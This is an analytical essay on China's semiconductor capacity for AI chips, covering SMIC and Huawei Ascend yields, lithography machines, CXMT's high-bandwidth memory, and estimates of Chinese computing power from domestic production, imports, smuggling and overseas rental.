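The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's Ascend chips had risen to close to 40 per cent. Triolo gives a lower figure of fewer than ten usable Ascend chips from a wafer with room for about sixty, which is a yield below 17 per cent. AEI cites an estimate as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which is still in development.

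| Yield | Where the figure comes from | Working chips out of 80 | Processors with two chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Upper limit implied by Triolo | about 14 | 7 |
| 20% | Low estimate for SMIC's 5 nm, cited by AEI | 16 | 8 |
| 40% | Approximate Financial Times figure for Ascend chips, February 2025 | 32 | 16 |
| 60% | Assumption | 48 | 24 |
| 80% | Assumption | 64 | 32 |

Raising the yield from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the output of working chips without any new machines. Two analysts who agree on how many wafers SMIC processes but assume different yields can therefore differ by a factor of two or more on how many Ascend chips Huawei gets.

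The same defect rate lowers yields more for AI chips than for phone chips, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. A 40 per cent yield on a 6.65 cm² chip implies a D of about 0.14. A 1.2 cm² phone processor made on the same line would have a yield of about 85 per cent. So Huawei could sell a new phone with a Chinese-made processor well before SMIC could make AI chips cheaply, and the phone would be only weak evidence that SMIC could do so.

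Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, from late 2025, shows how far SMIC's manufacturing process has come. It uses a process called N+3. A teardown found that SMIC had packed its transistors more densely but was still in the 7-nanometre class and well behind foreign rivals in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the Pro version's performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). AEI says SMIC has already sold chips that are "competitive with the US-led technological frontier", but that claim is hard to defend on this evidence.

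Cost is a separate problem. AEI puts SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50 per cent more expensive than TSMC's. If that means the cost of a wafer, and if TSMC's yield is 80 per cent (a guess) against SMIC's 20, the gap per working chip is much wider:

1.45 × 80/20 = 5.8

A working chip from SMIC would cost nearly six times as much as one from TSMC. An ordinary foundry customer would go elsewhere, but Huawei can't, and the state has reasons to help cover the difference.

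### How much of SMIC's capacity is advanced

SMIC could process 1.1168 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 and used 97.3 per cent of that capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) ("SMIC's third-quarter revenue and margin beat guidance"). The company counts in eight-inch equivalents. Advanced factories use twelve-inch (300-millimetre) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area:

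1,116,800 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 496,000 twelve-inch wafers a month

SMIC doesn't publish how much of this is 7-nanometre capacity, but its accounts suggest the share is small. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6 per cent of wafer revenue and industry and cars 19.3 per cent, and most chips for these uses don't need an advanced node. The share from smartphones, which presumably includes Huawei's Kirin chips, fell from 21.5 to 14.3 per cent in a year. Twelve-inch wafers earned 78.9 per cent of wafer revenue, according to the brokerage analysts 付 and 王 (2026) in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* ("Comment on SMIC's third-quarter results"), but factories also use that size for much older kinds of chip.

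凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned an average of about $1,008 per eight-inch equivalent wafer, or roughly $2,270 for the area of a twelve-inch wafer. That would be a very low price for a wafer that had been through about a hundred exposures, which also implies that most of SMIC's wafers are much simpler.

Huawei's shipments give another rough check. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips in the first half of 2026. If each contained two of the 665 mm² chips, Huawei needed 1.144 million of them in six months:

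At 40 per cent yield: 1,144,000 ÷ 32 ÷ 6 ≈ 6,000 wafers a month

At 17 per cent yield: 1,144,000 ÷ 14 ÷ 6 ≈ 14,000 wafers a month

That is between 1 and 3 per cent of SMIC's capacity, or less if Huawei was still using chips that TSMC made. SMIC also makes 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones and for other AI designers, so its total advanced output must be higher. Even if that output were several times higher, most of SMIC's wafers would still go to ordinary chips.

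SMIC can't simply convert its older production lines to make advanced chips. Those lines have the wrong mix of machines, and US export controls target the tools for making advanced chips.

The AI boom is also helping SMIC's ordinary lines. Third-quarter revenue rose by a third from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion. Zhao Haijun, the co-chief executive, credited faster growth in demand for AI-related chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). He named BCD chips (which manage power), specialty memory and controllers. Servers need these alongside their AI processors, and foundries can make them on older nodes. 付 and 王 report that SMIC has been moving capacity from phones and some consumer products to such chips, and that its managers expect wafers to stay scarce in 2027.

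Supporters of the acceleration case can still point to SMIC's record revenue. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, argues that US sanctions gave SMIC a captive AI market. Industry observers in Ma's article in the state-run Global Times say the move to domestic chips is now irreversible, whatever Washington does. SMIC's average wafer price rose about 11 per cent in a year, partly because it sold a different mix of products, and it can invest the extra income in advanced lines. But the record revenue doesn't settle the argument, because a shortage of chips can raise a foundry's earnings, and anyone who wanted the controls to limit China's AI chips would welcome the same shortage.

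### What the existing DUV machines can print

AEI tried to estimate how many advanced chips China could print with the machines it already has. ASML shipped 129 immersion systems worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers took about 90 of them (70 per cent) for $5 billion to $7 billion. The most common type can print at least 275 wafers an hour, so a machine that never stopped could make 2.4 million passes a year.

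AEI concludes that these 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. Its own figures allow a check. Eighty steps plus the extra exposures come to roughly 100 passes per wafer:

90 × 2,400,000 ÷ 100 ≈ 2.2 million wafers a year

This is only a rough figure, because no machine runs without stopping and a factory would print many of the simpler layers on older equipment. AEI also reports that Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million chips. At 32 working chips per wafer, that takes 50,000 wafers, or about 5 million passes. Two machines running day and night could do this, but Huawei would need eight or nine if real machines ran at only a quarter of the theoretical limit.

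The result therefore supports AEI's claim that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print enough chips to meet Huawei's target. It also shows that the total number of lithography machines can't be what keeps Ascends scarce. Most of the machines print other chips, and some models don't align accurately enough for 7 nanometres. The shortage has more to do with yield, memory and the other tools on advanced lines.

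It also weakens the case for AEI's proposal that Congress block further sales of capable DUV machines to all of China. If a small part of the current fleet is enough for Huawei's target, that ban would do little to reduce Ascend output in the next few years, though it would limit how far SMIC could expand later. AEI also proposes stopping ASML from servicing machines already in China. That would affect the current fleet, because the machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site.

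AEI puts China's present output at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. It also says that most of the 800,000 Ascends Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used chips that TSMC had made. AEI takes the low output as evidence that the EUV ban works, but warns that the ban may soon stop working because of the size of the DUV fleet. Both can be true, but the warning depends on SMIC raising its yields, and extra DUV machines alone don't do that.

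### CXMT and high-bandwidth memory

Since December 2024, foreign suppliers have needed a licence to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, is trying to replace those suppliers. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200.

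HBM is stacked DRAM, with tiny vertical wires running through each layer to the base. CXMT stacks eight layers and puts about 3,000 of these connections in each, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) ("CXMT's HBM3E mass production starts at the end of 2026"), a summary of a Reuters report. A stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 parallel lines. At the lower end of HBM3E's speed range, 9.2 billion bits a second on each line, that gives:

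1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,180 gigabytes a second

CXMT's product performs more like HBM3, the previous generation, which transfers about 820 gigabytes a second at its standard speed. The leading makers have moved on to HBM4.

Yield is the bigger problem. In October, Reuters put the yield at about 30 per cent for making the memory chips and 70 per cent for stacking and packaging them. A stack has to survive both stages:

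0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), also citing Reuters, gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. CXMT planned to start volume production within two months anyway.

The Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, which would take six 24-gigabyte stacks. At a yield of 21 per cent, CXMT would have to start about 29 stacks to get six good ones, while SK Hynix would have to start about nine. CXMT therefore uses about three times as much silicon for the same amount of HBM, and all of that silicon could have gone into phone or computer memory instead.

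CXMT is much further along in ordinary DRAM than in HBM. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reported that in September the company announced mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM platform and introduced two new low-power chips. This should help with HBM, since the quality of an HBM stack is limited by the DRAM in it.

CXMT's HBM would raise China's market share before it brought independence from foreign tools, because the company could still buy some American equipment as of September 2025. Its progress may show what a Chinese chipmaker can do with many foreign tools and a captive market, but it isn't evidence of what one could do with Chinese tools alone.

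The timing supports both sides of the dispute. Nearly two years after the December 2024 rule, CXMT's HBM was slower than its competitor's and had around a third of the yield, which suggests the rule held CXMT back. But without the rule, Huawei could have kept buying from Samsung and SK Hynix, and CXMT would have struggled to find a customer for such poor HBM.

YMTC has gone much further in its own market, NAND flash, but NAND is far too slow to supply data directly to an AI processor, so YMTC's success does not ease the HBM shortage. Its factories are more relevant here because they use Chinese etching and deposition machines every day.

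### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese toolmakers have had the most success with machines that add and remove material, which YMTC already uses for major steps. Naura was still testing its etching tools at 7 nanometres at the end of 2025.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) says that Chinese companies now outsell KLA in etching and deposition. KLA mainly sells inspection tools, so it is easy to outsell in those areas. The leading American companies in etching and deposition are Lam Research and Applied Materials, and YMTC was still using Lam's machines for key steps in 2024.

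SiCarrier's progress is harder to judge because it reportedly has large orders, but most of its products were said to be still under development in 2025. An order from a loyal or state-owned foundry may pay for a trial, so it doesn't prove that a machine already works in volume production.

Inspection tools detect defects and measure whether each pattern is in the right place. A factory can run without the best ones, but its engineers will take longer to find out why chips fail. In the simple model above, halving the number of defects would raise the yield on a large AI chip from 40 to about 63 per cent, so the same factory would produce over 50 per cent more working chips. SMIC's shortage of American inspection tools is therefore a serious handicap, especially because multi-patterning gives it many more alignments to check.

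There is much less public evidence that advanced lines use Chinese inspection tools than that they use Chinese etching tools. Captive customers should help the makers of inspection tools, as they helped the etching toolmaker AMEC. But a factory trying out an inspection tool has to trust its measurements, and it needs a better tool to check them.

| Step | Reported in volume use | Reported in trials | Announced or prototype |
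|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC and Naura on memory lines, Naura at 14 nm | Naura at 7 nm | – |
| Deposition | Piotech on memory lines | – | Much of SiCarrier's range, as of 2025 |
| DUV lithography | Some SMEE systems entering volume production, by the company's account | Aishengna's immersion machines | – |
| EUV lithography | – | – | A prototype machine and a separate light source |
| Inspection | Little public evidence on advanced lines | – | – |

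### Chinese DUV machines

Aishengna, the state-owned company behind China's first home-grown immersion machines, was founded in August 2023. It has registered capital of 7 billion yuan and no website. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Aishengna took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier that had begun testing a prototype in 2025. SMEE is Shanghai's long-established lithography company and SiCarrier has close links to Huawei, so the state seems to have decided to combine two competing efforts.

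The Information reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the customers. Reports disagree on whether any had arrived by the end of July. Reuters said on 29 July that the company was expected to deliver them during 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said on 30 July that all five had been delivered and that factories were testing them. Either way, the machines were still unproven, and the Reuters source said they were far from matching ASML's.

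By the arithmetic above, five machines as fast and accurate as ASML's could print Huawei's whole target for 2026 if they managed about 42 per cent of their theoretical limit. James's comparison of five machines a year with ASML's 130 is therefore misleading for AI chips. The number of machines Aishengna makes matters less than whether they can align dozens of exposures to within a few nanometres, all day, for months. Analysts at JP Morgan made a similar point in July, saying that high-volume production depends on yield, alignment, speed and "reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

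The news cast some doubt on a June prediction by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China would have immersion DUV on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The prediction could still turn out right, because five machines in testing are not commercial scale, but it was a surprise that production had started at all. ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent on the day of The Information's report, perhaps because investors had also expected a long wait.

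SMEE still sells lithography machines under its own name. It claims that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its chipmaking systems are Chinese and that the systems are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The share of Chinese components is a poor measure of independence, because a foreign government can still halt production by blocking exports if the imported components include the lens or the laser.

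Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography expert at Hanyang University in Seoul, is sceptical about such announcements. He said China caused a stir a few years ago with a DUV machine, but "I have yet to hear of it being used in mass production" (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

A Chinese machine would also need foreign photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the kind that immersion machines use (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Most of it comes from Japan. Photoresist doesn't keep for long, so a factory can't stockpile years of it the way SMIC stockpiled machines. If Japan stopped selling it, a factory would soon have trouble printing chips, even if all its scanners were Chinese.

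### The attempt to build an EUV machine

China has no EUV machine that can make chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, and in July 2026 it still described the machine as years from production.

EUV light is hard to make and handle. In ASML's machine, a laser vaporizes 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass, so the machine needs extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. It has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million.

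In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of one of these parts, the light source. The company claims that 90 per cent of the prototype's components are Chinese. The light source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

Power determines how fast the machine can work, because each bit of photoresist needs a certain amount of light. ASML's production machines have sources of about 250 watts or more. If a machine with a 250-watt source prints 160 wafers an hour, one with 15 watts would print about ten:

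160 × 15 ÷ 250 ≈ 10

A factory could hardly make money at that speed, though a laboratory could learn a lot. Langdao Silex also has to keep the source stable for long periods, and someone has to supply the mirrors and the rest of the machine. The experts Jo spoke to doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

They also suggested reasons to publicise a prototype so far from use. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity can bring in more money. Ahn thought China might be telling the United States that its restrictions are pointless and should be lifted. If so, the announcement serves the same purpose as Xu's thanks to the Americans. Both experts work in South Korea, whose chipmakers have much to lose from a Chinese EUV machine, but the 15-watt figure comes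 from the Chinese side.

### What China still buys abroad

Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 on tools from five foreign suppliers, by the count of the House select committee on China. The five were ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. CSIS put the Chinese toolmakers' share of the market at 25 per cent that year. If the five foreign companies had nearly all the rest, Chinese toolmakers sold about $13 billion:

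38 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 51

51 − 38 = 13

So Chinese factories were buying about three times as much from the five foreign companies as from domestic toolmakers, although the main US export controls had been in force since October 2022.

People who want tighter controls see these purchases as proof that the current ones have a large hole. AEI calls DUV sales a loophole for this reason, and the purchases fit McGuire's complaint about the gap between American and allied rules. They also make it hard to argue that a ban has already forced China to do without foreign tools, since most of those tools were not banned.

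Supporters of the acceleration case can answer that part of the $38 billion was panic buying caused by the threat of new controls, since factories don't usually buy machines years before they need them. This is plausible, but a factory full of ASML and Lam machines has less room for Chinese ones, so the threat may have delayed orders to domestic toolmakers before it increased them.

China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 but about 16 per cent of its net sales in the first half of 2026. Dutch export rules had become stricter in September 2024, Chinese factories had already stocked up, and ASML was selling more elsewhere. Competition from Chinese toolmakers can't explain much of the fall, because no Chinese immersion machine was in volume use.

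AEI's main example of a machine that slips through the export rules has a related problem. AEI says SMIC has been testing a tool designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre ones. But the news report AEI cites is about a Chinese immersion machine, which American and Dutch export rules cannot stop SMIC from buying. The rules can still keep foreign parts out of such machines, as AEI recommends elsewhere.

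These figures matter most for the timing of a service ban. If ASML's engineers left China now, SMIC would have to keep its Dutch machines running without them while Aishengna's were still in testing, and its output of advanced chips would probably fall. SMIC would also have a much stronger reason to put up with the faults in Aishengna's machines and help fix them. If the Chinese machines improve, a ban is likely to hurt SMIC less the longer the United States and its allies wait.

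## How much computing power China can make, buy and rent

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that by early 2026 Chinese companies could use about as much computing power as 2.8 million Nvidia H100s would provide, with more than a third of it located in other countries. Chinese-made chips provided just under a third of the total. The rest came from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, that Chinese companies had bought legally or smuggled in. Huawei and its rivals would have to make several times as many chips to replace the foreign ones.

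### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, analysts divide its computing power by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP

8,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 0.51 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in September that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About 1.07 million would be Ascend 950s and 430,000 the older 910C, which is worth about 0.77 of an H100 by ChinaTalk's figures:

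1,070,000 × 0.51 ≈ 546,000

430,000 × 0.77 ≈ 331,000

The total is 877,000, and Epoch AI's own figure is 880,000.

Measuring chips in H100-equivalents leaves out memory and software. Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, by ChinaTalk's estimate, and these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 at running finished models, so the total understates how many users those chips can serve. The measure probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of each chip's computing power unused.

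### Four sources of computing power

ChinaTalk counted the chips available to Chinese companies from every source, but most newer estimates cover only one source. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, covers smuggling. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made projections for overseas rental. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports those projections and an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm.

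| Source | H100-equivalents by early 2026 (ChinaTalk, April 2026) | Newer figures for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | 880,000 more from Huawei during the year (Epoch AI, September) |
| Licensed and other legal imports | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | Very roughly 80,000 H200s in the quarter to late October, at an assumed $30,000 each (from Nvidia's sales, November) |
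| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (193,500 to 1.35 million) | Chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts, over several years (Nanos and colleagues, December) |
| Overseas rental | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | About 1 million at the end of the year (IFP, October); 30% of the total (Hutong Research, November) |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | 4.6 million (IFP, October) |

IFP's total comes from ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"). It is 1.8 million higher than ChinaTalk's. Both put overseas rental at about 1 million, so the gap is in their figures for chips inside China, where IFP's is twice as high. Huawei's production during 2026 explains part of the gap. The rest must come from imports, smuggling or different assumptions.

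A second ChinaTalk estimate also came to 2.8 million, but it supports the first less than the match suggests, because it depends on an assumption about how much capacity was in use. Nick Corvino's companion article started from the computing power that China's AI models need and calculated a minimum of 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of total capacity was in use, which raised the estimate to 2.8 million. At 40 per cent, it would have been 1.4 million.

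ChinaTalk's figures for domestic chips and legal imports total 1.36 million H100-equivalents, which is at least in the right range compared with Chinese industry figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that a conference in China put the country's AI computing power at 788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. IDC's forecast for the end of that year comes to about 1.05 million.

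The row for legal imports probably leaves out many weaker chips. Few of the 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's count for the first half of 2026 can have been H200s, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) says the restricted B200 and B300 were not among them. If so, hundreds of thousands of legal chips are missing from the table, though each may have only a fraction of an H100's computing power.

### Yields and old memory

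SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and Huawei's redesign of the Ascend makes old estimates misleading. The 950 joins two chips of about 400 square millimetres each, against about 665 in the 910C. With the same defect rate, a 40 per cent yield on the larger chip becomes about 57 per cent on the smaller one, and about 143 of the smaller ones fit on a wafer instead of 80. One wafer is then enough for about 41 Ascend 950s or 16 910Cs:

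41 × 0.51 ≈ 21 H100-equivalents

16 × 0.77 ≈ 12 H100-equivalents

An analyst who knew how many wafers SMIC processed but missed the redesign would underestimate Huawei's output by about 40 per cent.

Epoch AI based its estimate on memory supply instead, because it thinks HBM limits Huawei's production more than anything else. It estimates that the 430,000 910Cs use Samsung memory left over from 2024 and memory smuggled in during 2025, and that another 80,000 chips, all 950DTs, use smuggled memory. Together these chips provide about 42 per cent of Huawei's computing power for 2026. Epoch assumes the old stock will run out by the end of the year. If Huawei has hidden more memory than Epoch thinks, it can keep making 910Cs in 2027. Otherwise, CXMT has to increase its HBM production just to keep Huawei's output from falling.

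Huawei has partly worked around the shortage. Half of its chips for the year, the 950PR version, probably use slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. These chips are best suited to reading a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation but involves fetching less data than writing the answer does.

### Smuggled chips

The confirmed cases are very small. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched procurement records and trade data and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it could count only chips that the documents named.

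Nanos and colleagues looked at trade statistics instead. China's figures for servers from Taiwan are 75 times as high, by value, as Taiwan's figures for servers sent to China. Much of that is innocent. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The prices are more suspicious. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary ones. The article puts the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips:

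$11,000,000,000 ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

If these were B300s, they would provide as much computing power as at least 500,000 H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling up to early 2026. But the trade category also includes ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the article.

The article's estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts is also hard to compare with the others. An H100 uses 700 watts. Assuming the rest of the server and the cooling double that, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's central estimate but still within its range.

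ChinaTalk's estimate came from a simulation that drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs. The first estimate was 240,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025. It rose to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the American server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The exact figure is not very reliable, since one criminal case raised it by 30 per cent.

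### Training models on rented chips

Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) ("The great migration of Chinese AI") retells how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to bring home only the trained model, a few hundred gigabytes. Later, Chinese engineers could do this work from their desks in Beijing or Hangzhou.

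Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk says the distance makes them unsuitable. Training needs fast links between the chips in a data centre, but the engineers' own connection can be slow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

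IFP expected overseas rental to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or about 22 per cent of the total, to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, or 32 per cent of a total of 8.8 million. IFP's "one-third" is therefore a forecast for the end of 2027, while Wang's similar estimate of 30 per cent is for the present.

If the November rule ended all overseas rental and nothing else changed, China would have roughly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. That is about a third less than the 8.8 million IFP had projected, but still more than the 4.6 million China had in October 2026. IFP's projection also included licensed imports and smuggling, though, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s. IFP expected American-designed chips to supply about 65 per cent of the 8.8 million, which leaves about 3.1 million from Chinese-designed chips, less than China had from all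 sources in October 2026.

Chinese companies may keep some of their rented capacity because BIS can license existing data centres and the rule for data centres doesn't cover those in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably do use chips in the United States, but prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially.

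### Nvidia's lead of more than 25 to 1

Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Nvidia's chips deliver more than 25 times as much computing power as Huawei's this year. The figure originally comes from Epoch AI. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, explain that Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and that each has about a seventh of the performance. Epoch's totals for 2026 give:

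23,000,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 26

At the edge of Epoch's error range, Huawei would reach 6 per cent of Nvidia's output, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

The ratio compares Huawei's production with Nvidia's worldwide sales. It is a poor guide to how much computing power China has, since so much of that comes from Nvidia. It also excludes Huawei's domestic rivals, whose chips add about 29 per cent to Huawei's total in ChinaTalk's count. If the same proportion holds for 2026, all Chinese designers together will make about 1.14 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's lead over them will be about 20 to 1.

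But Google and Amazon design AI chips too. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up 67 per cent of the world's AI computing power, Google's 18 per cent and Amazon's 11 per cent, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. If production in 2026 keeps these proportions, American-designed chips would total about 33 million H100-equivalents, 29 times the Chinese total. The two corrections nearly cancel out, so Epoch's ratio of 25 to 1 is a fair summary of American to Chinese production, although Epoch was measuring something else.

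IFP's estimate of Huawei's output is lower. In June testimony, Feith cited IFP's forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, while the United States would make 6.89 million, or 43 to 111 times as many. Epoch's 880,000 H100-equivalents equal 260,000 to 370,000 B300s, depending on whether one compares the chips' 4-bit or 8-bit performance. Epoch's estimate is therefore at least 1.6 times IFP's, but both are a few per cent of Nvidia's output or less.

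On Epoch's figures, a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would take it to 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore overstates the gap when it says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output.

The largest training runs also need many chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

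### What companies said after the November rule

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He expected it to delay the next versions of Tencent's AI models. But he said that in the longer run all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips, and that the domestic industry was progressing very fast, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

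Alibaba's Eddie Wu said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres, though it was still assessing the effects. Its spending on AI infrastructure had been growing fast. Executives on earnings calls have reason to prepare investors for bad news, and praising domestic chips pleases Beijing. But Lau admitted to a delay that reflects badly on his own company.

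Lenders and suppliers reacted too. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre intended to serve ByteDance. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, may be the most exposed. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that it got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, and that these data centres were vital to training Kimi K3. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million lease on B300 chips in Indonesia, which Huxiu says were meant for its next model, K4.

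DeepSeek kept its main training in China and has less to lose abroad, but it has to wait for chips at home. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, said that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. He expects Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot may have to rent from these rivals.

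Some of Chinese companies' trouble getting enough computing power began before the rule. In May, Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concluded, after visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, that a lack of computing power was holding them back. Moonshot closed Kimi to new paying members three days after K3 came out in July, because it was running out of capacity. On 4 November, Oracle cancelled a five-year deal worth about $7 billion to rent Tencent some 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, reportedly because American officials objected.

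### More orders for Huawei, less training for its customers

Lau's two statements are compatible, because a shortage can bring domestic chipmakers more orders while leaving their customers with fewer chips. Suppose an AI company has 100 units of computing power, 70 in China and 30 in Malaysia, and uses 50 to serve its users and 50 to train new models. It then loses the 30 units in Malaysia and orders enough Ascend chips from Huawei to replace them, but Huawei can deliver only 5 units' worth in the first year. Huawei has gained a large order, while the company has only 75 units. If it keeps serving all its users, it has 25 units left for training, half of what it had before.

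Huxiu reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 200 million daily users, and that serving them is taking computing power away from training models.

Huawei can't fill the extra orders straight away. It was already so short of chips in September that it shelved plans to sell them abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). More orders do let Huawei charge higher prices and give SMIC and CXMT more reason to expand. Replacing the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad would take more than a year of Huawei's entire production. Replacing the growth that IFP expected in 2027 would take another two years at the 2026 rate.

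So Chinese AI developers would be worse off in 2027, while most of any gain in chip production would come later. The gain may also be smaller than the orders suggest. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The estimate seems to leave out the 950PR, which doesn't appear to use HBM, but it shows that customers' spending can do little to raise Huawei's output until CXMT makes much more memory.

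### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese AI companies may need less computing power than these comparisons suggest. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much for training, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, says in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) that Chinese companies have responded to the restrictions with their own innovations. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that chip scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods Chinese developers have published.

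China may also have somewhat different goals. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines, partly because their access to computing power is limited. Some of these uses, such as inspecting products in a factory, don't need the world's best model.

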